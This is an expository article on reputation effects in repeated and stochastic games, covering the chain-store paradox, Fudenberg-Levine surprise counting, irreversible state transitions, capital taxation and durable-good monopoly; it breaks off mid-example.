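# Reputation in stochastic games with irreversible actions and partial control of the state

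## How a track record creates trust, and what a changing state adds

In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about what kind of player it is, based on what they have seen it do. For example, a firm may have a reputation for good work, or a government may have one for keeping its word on taxes. Economists have modelled reputations since the early 1980s, mostly with *repeated games*, in which players face the same choice many times and newcomers know how earlier rounds went. The central result is that a player with a track record can earn almost as much as if it had signed a binding promise to behave well, provided it cares enough about the future.

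In a repeated game, every round starts from the same place, but real situations often change between rounds. A company that has built a factory cannot turn it back into cash, and a bankrupt shop rarely reopens. A *stochastic game* allows for this by making payoffs depend on a state, which changes with what the players do. Some of these changes may be irreversible. Often the player deciding whether to trust can influence the state but not fully control it. It is harder to say whether a long record of good behaviour still earns trust under these conditions, and the answer varies a good deal from case to case.

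The theory grew out of a puzzle about a chain store. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) opens with it. A chain with shops in many towns faces one possible competitor per town, in turn, and loses money whenever it fights one. In the last town it has no reason to fight, since no later competitor is watching. It therefore has no reason to fight in the town before that, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. Every competitor should enter, and the chain should never fight. But if there are 1,000 towns and the chain has fought each of the first 100 entrants, the next entrant would probably expect a fight too. Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts gave an answer in 1982. Suppose competitors see a small chance that the chain is a type that fights every entrant. Then even a chain that dislikes fighting gains by acting tough early on, and competitors stay out until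 the last few towns. The number of towns in this final stretch depends on the size of that small chance, not on the total number of towns.

### A small game of trust

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. A firm chooses high or low effort, and a customer simultaneously chooses an expensive or a cheap product. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the customer's second.

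| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The expensive product is worth its price only if the firm has made an effort. If a customer thinks the probability of high effort is x, the expensive product is worth 3x to her and the cheap one is worth 2x + (1 − x), so she buys the expensive one when x is at least 1/2. The firm wants her to buy the expensive one, but effort costs it 1 whichever product she picks, and she cannot see the effort before she chooses.

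If the firm and the customer meet only once, the firm chooses low effort, the customer expects this and buys the cheap product, and each gets 1. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Both would do better with high effort and an expensive purchase, which would give the firm 2 and the customer 3.

If the firm could publicly commit to high effort, customers would buy the expensive product and the firm would earn 2. This is its *commitment payoff*, also called the Stackelberg payoff. (The firm could average nearly 2.5 by committing instead to choose high effort with probability slightly above one half, because customers would still buy the expensive product.) The firm's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which customers can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Here that is 1, because the worst customers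 can do is buy the cheap product, and the firm's best response is then low effort.

The firm now meets a new customer in every period, forever. Each customer buys once and cares only about her own purchase, but she knows what the firm did in every earlier period, which economists call *perfect monitoring*. The firm cares about all periods, but a payoff next period counts only δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the *discount factor* δ is between 0 and 1. Its overall payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs in all periods, with a total weight of 1 − δ^K on the first K. When δ is near 1, the firm is patient, and any short run of periods has little weight.

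### Why repetition alone settles little

The prospect of future sales can now keep the firm working hard. Suppose customers buy the expensive product until the firm shirks, and the cheap one from then on. A firm that shirks gets 3 once and 1 in every later period, a discounted average of 3 − 2δ. Working hard gives it 2. So if δ is at least 1/2, the firm works hard, and customers are right to expect it to.

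But there is also an equilibrium in which customers buy the cheap product in every period, whatever the firm has done. The firm then has no reason to make an effort, and customers are right not to expect any. Mailath reports that for δ of at least 1/2, every average payoff to the firm from 1 to 2 occurs in some equilibrium. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied this indeterminacy in general for long-lived players who face short-lived ones. Such results are called *folk theorems*, and they allow a patient player's equilibrium payoff to lie anywhere between its minmax payoff and an upper limit set by its opponents' self-interest.

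Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, trace the problem to the structure of a repeated game, in which the game that lies ahead after ten years of good service is identical to the game on the first day. That structure gives a customer no reason to think high effort is more likely now than it was then. Calling the trusting equilibrium a "reputation" does not supply a reason for trust.

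The firm's past behavior matters when customers are unsure what kind of firm they face. Call the firm the *informed player*, because only it knows its *type*, and the customers the *uninformed players*. The firm is probably a *normal type*, with the payoffs in the table. But customers give a small probability p to its being a *commitment type*, which chooses high effort in every period whatever it would gain by shirking, perhaps because its technology allows nothing else. The firm's past effort then affects what customers expect from it, because the commitment type always chooses high effort and the normal type may not.

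### Counting the surprises

The first case, which Mailath works through, is an equilibrium in which the normal firm never randomises. Either the firm always makes high effort and earns 2, or there is a first period in which it plans to shirk. If it works hard in that period instead, customers conclude that they face the commitment type, because a normal firm would have shirked, and everyone who comes later buys the expensive product. The firm has only one bad period, so it can count on at least 2δ, or 1.98 at a discount factor of 0.99. This rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the firm.

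If a normal firm randomises, high effort doesn't prove that a firm is the commitment type. If p is 1% and customers expect a normal firm to work hard with probability 40%, the total probability of high effort is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.41. Seeing high effort then raises their belief in the commitment type from 1% to 0.01 / 0.41, or roughly 2.5%, by Bayes' rule. This increase is modest, so a firm that wants trust will need several. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a way to bound the number of increases without working out the equilibrium.

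The commitment type works hard for certain, so after each period of high effort Bayes' rule reduces to a single division:

new belief in the commitment type = old belief / probability that customers had given to high effort

The divisor is never above 1, so the belief never falls while the firm keeps working hard. If customers had given high effort a probability of at most q, the belief rises by a factor of at least 1/q. Call such a period a surprise. After K surprises the belief is at least p / q^K. But a belief is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so p / q^K ≤ 1, and taking logarithms gives

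K ≤ log p / log q.

In Mailath's game, a customer buys the cheap product only if she thinks the probability of high effort is 1/2 or less. So q is 1/2, and each time a customer buys the cheap product and the firm exerts high effort anyway, the next customer's belief at least doubles. Starting from 1%, it rises to at least 2%, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%. A seventh doubling would take it past 100%. A firm that always exerts high effort will therefore lose at most six customers to the cheap product in any equilibrium, whatever mix of good and bad periods customers expect from a normal firm.

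More demanding customers take longer to convince. Suppose they buy the expensive product only if they are more than 90% sure of high effort, and everything else is as before. Then q is 0.9, and each surprise raises the belief by only about a ninth. Since log 0.01 / log 0.9 is about 43.7, there can be at most 43 surprises.

| Surprises so far | Belief in the commitment type is at least |
|---|---|
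| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 8.2% |
| 30 | 24% |
| 40 | 68% |
| 43 | 93% |

The firm earns 0 in each of the 43 bad periods, because it makes the effort and sells the cheap product, and it earns 2 in every other period. In the worst case, the bad periods all come at the very beginning, when they count most.

| Discount factor | Weight of the first 43 periods | Average payoff the firm can count on |
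|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 35% | 1.30 |
| 0.999 | 4% | 1.92 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee is worthless, since the firm can always get 1 by shirking. At 0.99 it is worth something, and at 0.999 the firm is close to its commitment payoff. The number 43 does not depend on the discount factor, so the guarantee improves here only because the firm is more patient.

One step remains. The firm may not in fact follow the plan of always working hard. But the plan is open to it, and in a Nash equilibrium no player has a better option than the strategy it uses. So the normal firm must earn at least this much in every Nash equilibrium. That is the theorem of 1989: if customers give any positive probability to the commitment type, the lowest equilibrium payoff of a patient enough normal type comes as near to the commitment payoff as one likes. (The theorem concerns commitment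 to a single definite action, hence a payoff of 2 and not 2.5.)

The result still holds with a much smaller p. Only the logarithm of p matters, so cutting p from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the 43 periods only to 131. The division above also works whatever other kinds of firm customers think possible, such as one that works hard only in even periods, or one that works hard up to some date and shirks ever after. Wolitzky adds that the proof doesn't require a full equilibrium, only that customers respond sensibly to some strategy of the normal firm and that this strategy is itself a sensible response to them.

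Customers must give the right commitment type some probability, however small. Mailath notes that the set of equilibria hardly changes if customers think the firm is either normal or a type that always shirks.

Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) drops perfect monitoring. Customers see only a noisy sign of effort, such as whether a meal was good. Under this *imperfect monitoring*, a run of bad luck can hurt an honest firm's standing. But if effort changes the odds of a good meal, a firm that keeps trying will do better than sceptics predict, and with high probability the number of periods in which they badly mispredict is again limited. The commitment payoff is still a lower bound, and the result now includes commitment to lotteries, though under noise a normal firm's reputation eventually fades.

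### What the bound leaves open

All this concerns the firm's payoff. The theorem doesn't imply that a patient firm with a reputation to lose will behave well, and Wolitzky says explicitly that the firm need not always take the commitment action in equilibrium.

Customers may also never learn which type of firm they are dealing with. If the normal firm works hard in every period too, customers expect high effort with probability 1, so each update divides their belief in the commitment type by 1 and leaves it at p. They are sure what the firm will do next, which is all they need for a one-time purchase, but they know no more than before about why it does it.

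Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how often a patient normal firm takes the commitment action, counting each period with its discount weight. They assume perfect monitoring, a commitment payoff above the minmax payoff, and a commitment action that the firm would like to abandon once others trust it. Under those conditions, the frequency can be anything between a floor and 100%. Some equilibria come arbitrarily close to the floor, and none falls materially below it if the firm is patient enough.

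For Mailath's table, their formula gives a floor of 1/3. In two thirds of the periods, the firm works hard with probability 1/2, which is just enough for customers to buy the expensive product, and it earns 2.5 on average. In the remaining third, it shirks openly, customers buy the cheap product, and it earns 1. Its overall average is 2, which equals the commitment payoff, though it works hard only a third of the time. Customers average 4/3, compared with the 3 they would get from a firm that always worked hard.

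So the guarantee protects the player with the reputation, and the people who trust that player may get little of the benefit. They do better when they are more suspicious. If customers insist on 90% confidence, the same formula gives a floor of 82%. Li and Pei therefore suggest that a regulator who wants more effort could tax the expensive product or subsidise the cheap one.

### When the state moves

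In the argument so far, a mistake of too much caution or too much trust lasts for only one period. A customer who declines the expensive product loses only that purchase, and the next customer faces the same choice on the same terms.

A stochastic game removes this reassurance. It adds a state that affects payoffs and a *transition rule*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the players' actions. In a two-state example, a buyer runs her business on an old system, and a supplier, the informed player, offers to replace it. While the old system runs, she can wait or have the new one installed. Installation may fail, but is more likely to succeed if the supplier works hard.

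| State now | Buyer | Supplier | Chance that the new system runs next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | waits | (nothing to do) | 0% |
| Old system | installs | high effort | 90% |
| Old system | installs | low effort | 50% |
| New system | any action | any effort | 100% |

The last row makes the new system an *absorbing state*, which the game never leaves once it enters. Installing is an *irreversible action* because, once it succeeds, the buyer cannot return to the old system or to anything as good for her if the supplier turns out to be bad. She has *partial state control* because she can keep the old system for certain by waiting, but cannot bring about the new one alone, since that also depends on the supplier's effort and luck.

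Suppose the buyer earns 1 per period with the old system. With the new one, she earns 3 when the supplier works hard and 0 when he shirks, as with the expensive product before. The supplier either always works hard (the steady type) or shirks from the day the new system starts. If she cannot switch back, she must believe he is steady with probability at least 1/3 when the new system starts to expect to do at least as well as before. If she could switch back after one bad period, the worst outcome would be a single period at 0 followed by her old income. With a discount factor of 0.9, a probability of about 5% would then be enough. The supplier is the same in both cases, so she needs about seven times as much confidence only because she cannot undo the switch.

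### Where the count can fail

Fudenberg and Levine argue that in any period, customers either expect good behaviour and trust, or don't expect it and are surprised when they see it. They can be surprised only a limited number of times. A changing state can undermine this argument in three places.

When the state can change irreversibly, players may learn too late. Forty-three surprises matter little to a patient firm if the game continues afterwards. But if each of those periods carries a 5% chance of driving the firm out of business for good, it has about an 11% chance of surviving all 43. In the worst case, the payoff it can count on then falls from nearly 2 to about 0.22, however patient it is, because patience reduces the weight of a bad beginning but not of a permanent bad state. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) starts from this reliance on a long horizon. The uninformed players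 can also be harmed. *Reputation in Dynamic Games* (Celentani and Pesendorfer, 1996) points to strategies that lead to a very undesirable state unless these players respond well from the outset. By the time they understand what the informed player is doing, they may be unable to leave that state.

The uninformed player may also fear being trapped. Our buyer will depend on the new system for years, so she needs to predict how the supplier will behave throughout that time, and a record is much weaker evidence about that than about a single purchase today. Suppose a supplier serves her perfectly until the installation and shirks ever after. Until then he behaves exactly like a steady supplier, so by Bayes' rule a clean record of any length leaves the odds between the two unchanged. In the repeated game, customers could tolerate this suspicion because a firm that turned bad would disappoint them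 only once. Here it can be enough to deter the buyer. Celentani and Pesendorfer observe that households may not invest in long-lived capital until the government convinces them that capital taxes will be low for many periods ahead. The count can be made over stretches of many periods to deal with this, but when the uninformed players are as patient as the informed one, Celentani and Pesendorfer's result also requires that a player who has taken a wrong turn can return, within a bounded time, to a path at least as good.

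Because the buyer fears the trap, she uses the control she has and waits. In the language of stochastic games she is *blocking*, taking an action that prevents a transition the informed player's strategy needs. The supplier could prove himself only with the new system running, so he never gets the chance. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem covers games in which both sides move at once, so a customer who bought the cheap product still left a record of the firm's effort for the next customer. They note that when one side moves first, different strategies of the informed player can look the same to an observer, and the bound needs modification. The supplier might look after the old system impeccably while the buyer waits, but a shirker who hopes for the contract would do the same. She therefore expects good service and learns nothing from it about whether he would shirk on the new system, so she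 never comes to trust him, however patient he is.

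## Taxing capital: a reputation that works because choices can be undone

Households deciding whether to invest in a country have a worry like the buyer's, because the government may later tax away the returns. They can't get their money back once they invest, and they must guess what the government will do for years to come. A patient government can still earn their trust. Celentani and Pesendorfer proved this for a broad class of stochastic games, and taxing capital was their first example.

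### One government and very many households

Their model has one large player, the informed one, and a continuum of small players, each a negligible part of the whole. The large player can be a government and the small players households. All of them live forever. Each household has its own state, such as whether it owns capital, and the aggregate state is the share of households in each individual state. In every period, the government and the households act at the same time. A household's next state depends on its current state, its own action, the government's action, and the actions of the population as a whole.

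After each period, everyone sees what the government did and how many households in each state took each action, but not what any particular household did. Under this assumption, which Celentani and Pesendorfer call anonymity, the public record stays the same if a single household acts differently. Nobody can reward or punish that household individually, so it does whatever is best for itself given the taxes it expects.

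In a repeated game, anonymous households would behave like one-time customers, however long they lived, because nothing a household did today would affect its own future. In a game with states, though, a household that invests this year has to forecast taxes for as long as it owns the capital. The government's best promise is also usually a plan that changes over time rather than one fixed action.

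A continuum of small players is an idealisation that can mislead. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, point out that a game with finitely many players can have radically different equilibria from the same game with a continuum, because a large player that sees every action exactly can react to one deviation among millions. They find that the difference disappears when players observe actions with some noise, as long as the total noise does not vanish too quickly as the population grows. Pesendorfer, Levine and Fudenberg, in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, obtain the same limit even when the large player gets a separate noisy signal about each small player, if the number of actions it controls stays bounded. Anonymity is therefore a fair approximation for a tax authority with imperfect information about millions of people, but a poor one for a government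 that deals with three investors.

### The temptation to tax what already exists

A tax on existing capital can't discourage the investment that created it, since that has already happened. So in the standard models of optimal taxation that Barro and Chari (2024) describe in *Taxation of Capital*, a planner who can fix all future tax rates taxes whatever assets exist at the start and promises not to do so again. But a planner who takes over one period later has the same temptation and will typically break the promise. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Barro and Chari mention the policymaker's reputation as one possible way to sustain such a plan.

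In Celentani and Pesendorfer's example, every household earns 1 from its labour in each period. A household can spend 1/2 once to get a unit of capital that yields 1 in every later period, and further investment adds nothing. The government needs revenue of 1 per household in each period. A capital tax costs households exactly what it raises, while a labour tax that raises 1 costs them c > 1 because it distorts their work. The government wants households to be as well off as possible, but it faces a penalty for missing its revenue target that is large enough that it prefers to raise the money.

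The payoffs below assume that c is 1.5 and leave out the one-off cost of investing.

| Situation | How the government raises 1 | Payoff per household and period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns capital | labour tax | 1 − c = −0.5 |
| Everyone owns capital, the government leaves it untaxed | labour tax | 2 − c = 0.5 |
| Everyone owns capital, the government takes all the income from it | capital tax | 1 |

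The government here shares the households' interests, and the conflict is only about timing. Once the capital exists, taxing it fully is best for everyone taken together, but households that expect this will not invest.

If households are certain that the government is the normal type, nobody invests in any Nash equilibrium, and the government gets 1 − c, which is negative. This holds however patient the players are, provided the government is at least as patient as the households. Celentani and Pesendorfer prove this in a 1992 discussion paper. Roughly, the argument is that capital never wears out, so the stock can only grow, and the government has a reason to spare it only while this attracts further investment. As the stock nears its final size, there is little investment left to attract, but sparing capital still costs c − 1 per period for every unit in place, because the government has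 to raise the money through the more expensive labour tax. So at some point the government taxes capital fully and for good. The last households to invest would foresee this and keep their money, and the households before them would then do the same.

*Sustainable Plans* (Kehoe and Chari, 1989) characterises all the equilibrium outcomes of a related model without commitment types. When players are patient, these include the good outcome and many others. In Celentani and Pesendorfer's example, however, the good outcome is not an equilibrium, so reputation must do more than select the best of several equilibrium outcomes.

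### How much the government must promise

Let δ be a household's discount factor and β the government's. The government's most generous promise would be never to tax capital. An investment of 1/2 would then return δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ) in present value, which exceeds 1/2 when δ > 1/3. If δ is below 1/3, no promise about capital taxes would persuade a household to invest.

Above 1/3, a more limited promise is enough. In Celentani and Pesendorfer's commitment strategy, the government sets the capital tax at zero until every household has invested, and gives them just enough tax-free income to repay them. From then on it takes all income from capital. The number of tax-free periods is the smallest whole number τ for which

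δ + δ² + … + δ^τ > 1/2.

At a discount factor of 0.4, the first tax-free period is worth 0.4 to the household, which is too little. A second period adds 0.16 and brings the total to 0.56, so the government must promise two. At 0.9, one period is enough. The government must promise more periods as the discount factor approaches its lower limit, and at 0.34 it must promise four.

Households don't gain by waiting either. A household that waits one period while the tax is zero saves (1 − δ)/2 by paying later but loses income worth δ, which is more than it saves exactly when δ is above 1/3.

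The best promise ends in a 100% tax, but households know this when they invest, and the tax-free periods have repaid them by then. Afterwards, each household gets 1 per period, compared with 0.5 if the government never taxed capital. Households share fully in the benefit of trust, while Li and Pei's customers may not.

With δ = 0.4 and c = 1.5, the government's payoff under this plan is −1 in the period when everyone invests, 0.5 in each of the two tax-free periods, and 1 in every later period. A patient government that could commit to the plan would therefore average almost 1 per period.

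### Counting doubtful periods

Suppose households give a small probability p to a commitment type that follows this plan whatever happens. In the repeated game, the limit on surprises applied only to the customers' forecast of the next action. But a household with a discount factor of 0.4 that invests today earns its money in the next two periods, so it needs a forecast for the present period and the two after it.

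Celentani and Pesendorfer extend the count to forecasts of any length T. Call a period doubtful if households give a probability of at most q to the government's keeping to the plan in all of the next T periods, starting with the present one. If the government does in fact always keep to it, then

number of doubtful periods ≤ T × log p / log q.

The proof uses the same division as before. In each of T periods of planned behaviour, households divide their belief in the commitment type by the probability they gave that period's action. The product of these T probabilities is the probability they gave at the start to the whole run of planned actions. If that probability was at most q, their belief rises by a factor of at least 1/q by the end of the run.

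The first run of T periods starts at the first doubtful period, and each later run starts at the first doubtful period after the previous run ends. These runs don't overlap, and there are at most log p / log q of them because the belief can't exceed 1. Each contains at most T doubtful periods, so there are at most T log p / log q doubtful periods in total.

With p at 1% and q at 0.9, the ratio of the logarithms is about 43.7, as it was for the demanding customers.

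| Length of the forecast, T | Doubtful periods at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43 |
| 3 | 131 |
| 10 | 437 |
| 100 | 4,370 |

For a household at δ = 0.4, investing is better than never investing if the probability of getting both tax-free periods is at least 0.5 / 0.56, or about 89%. Suppose households invest once they are more than 90% sure. They might prefer to wait for more evidence, which would raise this threshold. According to the table, there are then at most 131 doubtful periods. Suppose also that these all come first and that nobody invests during them, so the government gets −0.5 in each.

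| Government's discount factor β | Average payoff from keeping to the plan |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.81 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 |

Without investment the average would be −0.5 at every discount factor. With longer forecasts, a government must give up more to build a reputation, but one that is patient enough can still bear the loss.

### Why caution does not stop the learning

In this model, the government sets a capital tax rate in every period, and everyone sees it even when nobody invests and there is no capital to tax. Households can therefore learn more than the cautious buyer did.

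That alone wouldn't be enough. A government could keep the rate at zero while there is nothing to tax and plan to raise it once investment is widespread. Households that hold back would never see it raise the rate. But no single household has to fear this plan, because its own investment doesn't make investment widespread. If the others hold back and the rate stays at zero, a household that invests pays no tax. So if households expect zero rates for the next few periods, each wants to invest now. If they don't expect this, the zero rates surprise them and raise their belief in the commitment type. Celentani and Pesendorfer remark that households may never learn what the government would do in situations that don't arise, but that this doesn't matter because no single household can bring such a situation about.

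The buyer could install the new system and so create the situation in which a bad supplier would start to shirk. Anonymity is therefore essential to the result, which is a reason for caution about applying it to a government and one big investor.

### The theorem for a patient government

Celentani and Pesendorfer turn the count into a general result by dividing the infinite game into long blocks of T periods. A household with a fixed discount factor below 1 cares little about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, all the periods more than 30 away together carry about 4% of the total weight. So if households are nearly sure that the government will keep to its plan throughout a long block, they respond almost optimally to it, except perhaps near the end of the block.

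Blocks don't overlap, so by the argument above at most 43 of them can begin in doubt if p is 1% and q is 0.9. Celentani and Pesendorfer use a cruder count, which makes no difference in the limit. In the rest, the government earns nearly what it could get by commitment. As β approaches 1, the weight of a fixed number of doubtful blocks in the government's payoff goes to zero. As before, the normal government can't earn less in equilibrium than it would by imitating the commitment type.

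Their Theorem 1 considers a government that becomes ever more patient while the households' discount factor stays fixed. In every Nash equilibrium, the government's payoff is eventually at least almost as high as the best average it could get by committing to a plan over a long finite stretch, if households respond nearly optimally and the stretch starts from the worst aggregate state that could arise under the plan. Starting from the worst state does not weaken the result in the tax example, because households without capital can still invest, but it will matter for an economy opening to trade. A patient government in the tax example gets almost 1 in every Nash equilibrium, provided δ is above 1/3.

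The theorem requires households to give some probability, however small, to every type in a family of commitment types. The family has one type for every block length and degree of precision, and each type restarts its plan at the beginning of every block.

The government's type must also be permanent, but real governments get replaced. Barro and Chari recall that the Soviet Union defaulted on all the Czars' bonds, whereas France after the Second World War did not fully repudiate the bonds of earlier governments. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, studied a simpler tax game in which the government's type can change without households seeing it. Households decide afresh each period whether to produce. An opportunistic government can charge the normal tax or take everything, while a low-tax type always charges the normal tax.

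If types are permanent, one confiscation permanently reveals that the government is an opportunist. A patient opportunist therefore never confiscates, at least in a *Markov equilibrium*, where players' actions depend only on beliefs about the type. If types can change, households that have just lost everything still believe there is a small chance that a better government has since taken over. Trust can then recover, so the punishment for confiscating is no longer permanent.

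Suppose the government's type changes with probability 1% per period in either direction, and producing costs half of what a household keeps after the normal tax. By Phelan's formula, households' belief that the government is the low-tax type is 1% after a confiscation, then rises to about 3, 7, 14, 29 and 58% over the next five periods if the government takes no more than the normal tax. Meanwhile, an opportunistic government randomises between confiscating and taking the normal tax, and more and more households produce. After the fifth good period, all households produce, and a government that is still opportunistic confiscates for certain, because waiting longer would bring it no more trust. Phelan finds this pattern however unlikely a change of type is, so behaviour depends a good deal on whether trust can ever recover after a confiscation. He also describes another equilibrium, in which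 players condition on more than beliefs.

### When households are just as patient

Theorem 1 assumes that the government is much more patient than the households. This is awkward for tax policy, where the government's aims usually reflect those of the people it taxes. Theorists also often justify high discount factors by supposing that periods are short, but short periods raise the households' discount factor too.

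The earlier proof then fails. A block must be long enough for households to care little about what comes after it, so more patient households require longer blocks. The 30 periods needed at a discount factor of 0.9 become about 315 at 0.99 and 3,160 at 0.999. If the government has the same discount factor as households, 43 blocks of this length account for practically all the weight in its payoff in all three cases. A more patient government is more willing to build a reputation, but the time it needs to build one grows as fast as its patience.

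Celentani and Pesendorfer avoid this problem by considering how much a household can harm its own future within a block. Their *reversibility condition* requires that after any departure from a plan, a household can return within a bounded time to the path it left or to one at least as good.

In symbols, let z(h, σ, z₀) be the state that a household reaches if it starts in state z₀ and follows plan σ while the public history is h. Two states are related if a household could have reached either of them from the same start during the same public history. One state dominates another if, for every plan from the second, there is a plan from the first that a sufficiently patient household finds at least as good, whatever the government's type. The transition rule is reversible if there is a number N such that, for all related states z′ and z″ and every plan σ, there is a plan σ̃ for which

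z(h, σ̃, z″) dominates z(h, σ, z′) after at most N periods.

The same N must work for all states, all plans and all types of government.

In the tax example, a household can't undo an investment in the everyday sense, because it never recovers the 1/2 it spent and the capital lasts forever. But owning capital is never worse for the future than not owning it, since the worst the government can do is take the income. A household without capital can get it in one period, whatever the government does. So N is 1. A household that invests too early loses at most 1/2, and one that invests too late loses the income from the periods it waited, but neither mistake prevents it from doing better later.

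By Theorem 2, under this condition and with the corresponding commitment types, the guarantee holds even when the government and the households become patient together. As their common discount factor approaches 1, the government's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is close to its best commitment payoff or higher, again starting from the worst state the plan could lead to.

The proof compares a household's choices within a block with a simple alternative. The household could do whatever is best for the block alone until N periods before the end, then use those N periods to move to a state at least as good as the one it would otherwise have ended in. It loses at most N periods' worth of payoff by doing this. If N is 1 and 100 periods of the block remain, the average loss over those periods is at most 1% of the highest possible payoff. So a household that is confident about the government's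 plan for the block gives up very little by treating the block as if it stood alone, and its equilibrium choices must do nearly as well as this alternative.

N doesn't grow with patience, so the blocks can keep a fixed length. If each block lasts 100 periods, 43 doubtful blocks last 4,300 periods. Their weight in the discounted payoff is about 35% at a common discount factor of 0.9999 and about 4% at 0.99999. As in the repeated game, patience reduces the payoff lost while building a reputation.

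Very patient households still have reason to invest, even though one or two tax-free periods are a small reward when averaged over a whole block. Under the commitment strategy, the tax stays at zero as long as a noticeable share of the population has not invested. Those who wait lose an income of 1 in every period, and this loss accumulates over a long block. The government's average therefore still comes close to 1.

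### Which transition rules qualify

Reversibility holds trivially in repeated games because there is no state to change. It also holds when only the large player's actions change the state, since a household then can't put itself in the wrong state. Celentani and Pesendorfer describe two other, more interesting classes of games in which it holds.

In one class of games, the states can be ranked so that each higher state is at least as good for the household as those below it, and the household can reach the top state from any other, whatever the large player does. Physical capital and education fit this description if the government can tax their returns but can't stop people from accumulating them. The tax example belongs to this class and has two states.

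In the other class, the states form a chain. A household can stay where it is or move one state in either direction, and the large player can't prevent any of these moves. No state needs to be better than the others. A farm that can add or give up one field a year would be an example. If the states are numbered from 0 to K, a household that has gone the wrong way can reach any other state in at most K periods, so N equals K.

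In both classes, a household controls its own position but not the aggregate state. This is more than the partial control the buyer had. Celentani and Pesendorfer compare their condition with one that Dutta used to prove a folk theorem for stochastic games. Dutta's condition requires that the payoffs players can achieve in the long run not depend on where the game starts. Both conditions ensure that one player's deviation can't permanently change what is achievable.

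The condition fails when a household can get permanently stuck in a state worse than another it might have reached, as when someone buys a durable good just before the price falls.

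## Selling a durable good: buyers who cannot undo a purchase

A shop that sells a good people buy once and keep for years competes with its own future prices. After the keenest customers have bought at a high price, the shop can sell to the others only by cutting the price. But keen customers can foresee the cut and wait for it. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that even a monopolist would therefore lose nearly all its power over prices. If it can change its price quickly and its customers are patient, it must start near the competitive price.

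The seller could escape this if customers believed it would never cut its price. So the seller is the informed player, the customers are the uninformed players, and the seller wants a reputation for toughness. Unlike the households, who gained by trusting the government's promise, customers who believe this seller pay more.

In Celentani and Pesendorfer's example, half of a large population of buyers value the good at 5 and the other half at 2. Each buyer wants only one unit, and the good costs nothing to make. In every period the seller names a price, and each buyer who doesn't yet own the good either buys or waits. A buyer who pays 4 stays in the state of having bought at 4, even if the price later falls to 2. That state is therefore absorbing, so the reversibility condition fails.

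All the seller's payoffs below are present values per member of the population. If the seller could commit to one price forever, it would choose 5, sell to half the buyers and earn 5/2. At a price of 2, it would sell to everyone and earn 2.

### Why eager buyers wait

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, worked out what happens when the seller can't commit to future prices and buyers know it. They imagine a supplier of mineral water who can pump any amount for free and change his price at will. Although he can run through all the prices in a moment, he can't charge each customer nearly the most she would pay, because she knows he will soon reach the lowest price and may as well wait for it.

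In the example, the seller will charge 2 once the high-value buyers have bought. A high-value buyer who waits one period for that price gains 3, which is worth 3δ to her now, so she won't pay more than 5 − 3δ today. If the seller has the same discount factor, it earns

½ × (5 − 3δ) + ½ × 2δ = 2.5 − δ/2.

| Discount factor | Opening price | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.05 |
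| 0.99 | 2.03 | 2.005 |

With patient players the seller gets about 2, which is what it would get by charging everyone the lowest valuation at the start. Gul and colleagues prove that, except in coincidental cases, there is only one equilibrium path whenever the lowest valuation is above the cost of production. The price falls step by step, and everyone has bought after a finite number of periods. The result is for *subgame-perfect* equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response after every possible history. This rules out empty threats, such as to go on charging 5 when the only buyers left value the good at 2.

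### What toughness could earn

Suppose the seller could commit to a high price now and a price of 2 after a long delay. The delay matters to both sides. If a high-value buyer gives the later date a weight of b, she will pay 5 − 3b now. If the seller gives it a weight of s, the plan earns

½ × (5 − 3b) + ½ × 2s = 2.5 − 1.5b + s.

When the seller is far more patient than the buyers, it can choose a delay that makes b almost 0 but leaves s almost 1. It then earns nearly 7/2, the total value in this market. When both are equally patient, b equals s and the payoff is 5/2 − b/2. The seller then does best by never cutting the price, which makes b zero and earns 5/2, because any delay long enough to stop eager buyers from waiting also destroys the value of the later sales.

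Celentani and Pesendorfer show that reputation can earn the seller the 7/2. In their commitment plan, the seller charges just under 5 for a fixed number of periods. If half of the population has bought by then, the seller cuts the price to just under 2. Otherwise, it repeats the high-price periods. Since the price falls only after half the buyers have paid the high one, buyers' mistakes cannot leave the seller with only low-price sales. If prices move in steps of 1/6 and buyers have a discount factor of 0.9, the high price must last 28 periods. Under Theorem 1, a much more patient seller can then count on about 3.33 in every Nash equilibrium, and on nearly 7/2 if the price steps are finer.

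An irreversible purchase doesn't by itself prevent reputation effects, because a buyer who cares little about prices 28 periods from now doesn't need to know much about them.

### A buyer as patient as the seller

Suppose the seller and buyers share a discount factor of 0.99. With price steps of 1/6, the highest price below 5 is 29/6, about 4.83, and the highest below 2 is 11/6, about 1.83. Buyers believe the seller is normal except for a small probability, say 1% each, on two commitment types. The tough type charges 29/6 forever. The late cutter charges 29/6 for T = 100 periods and 11/6 after that.

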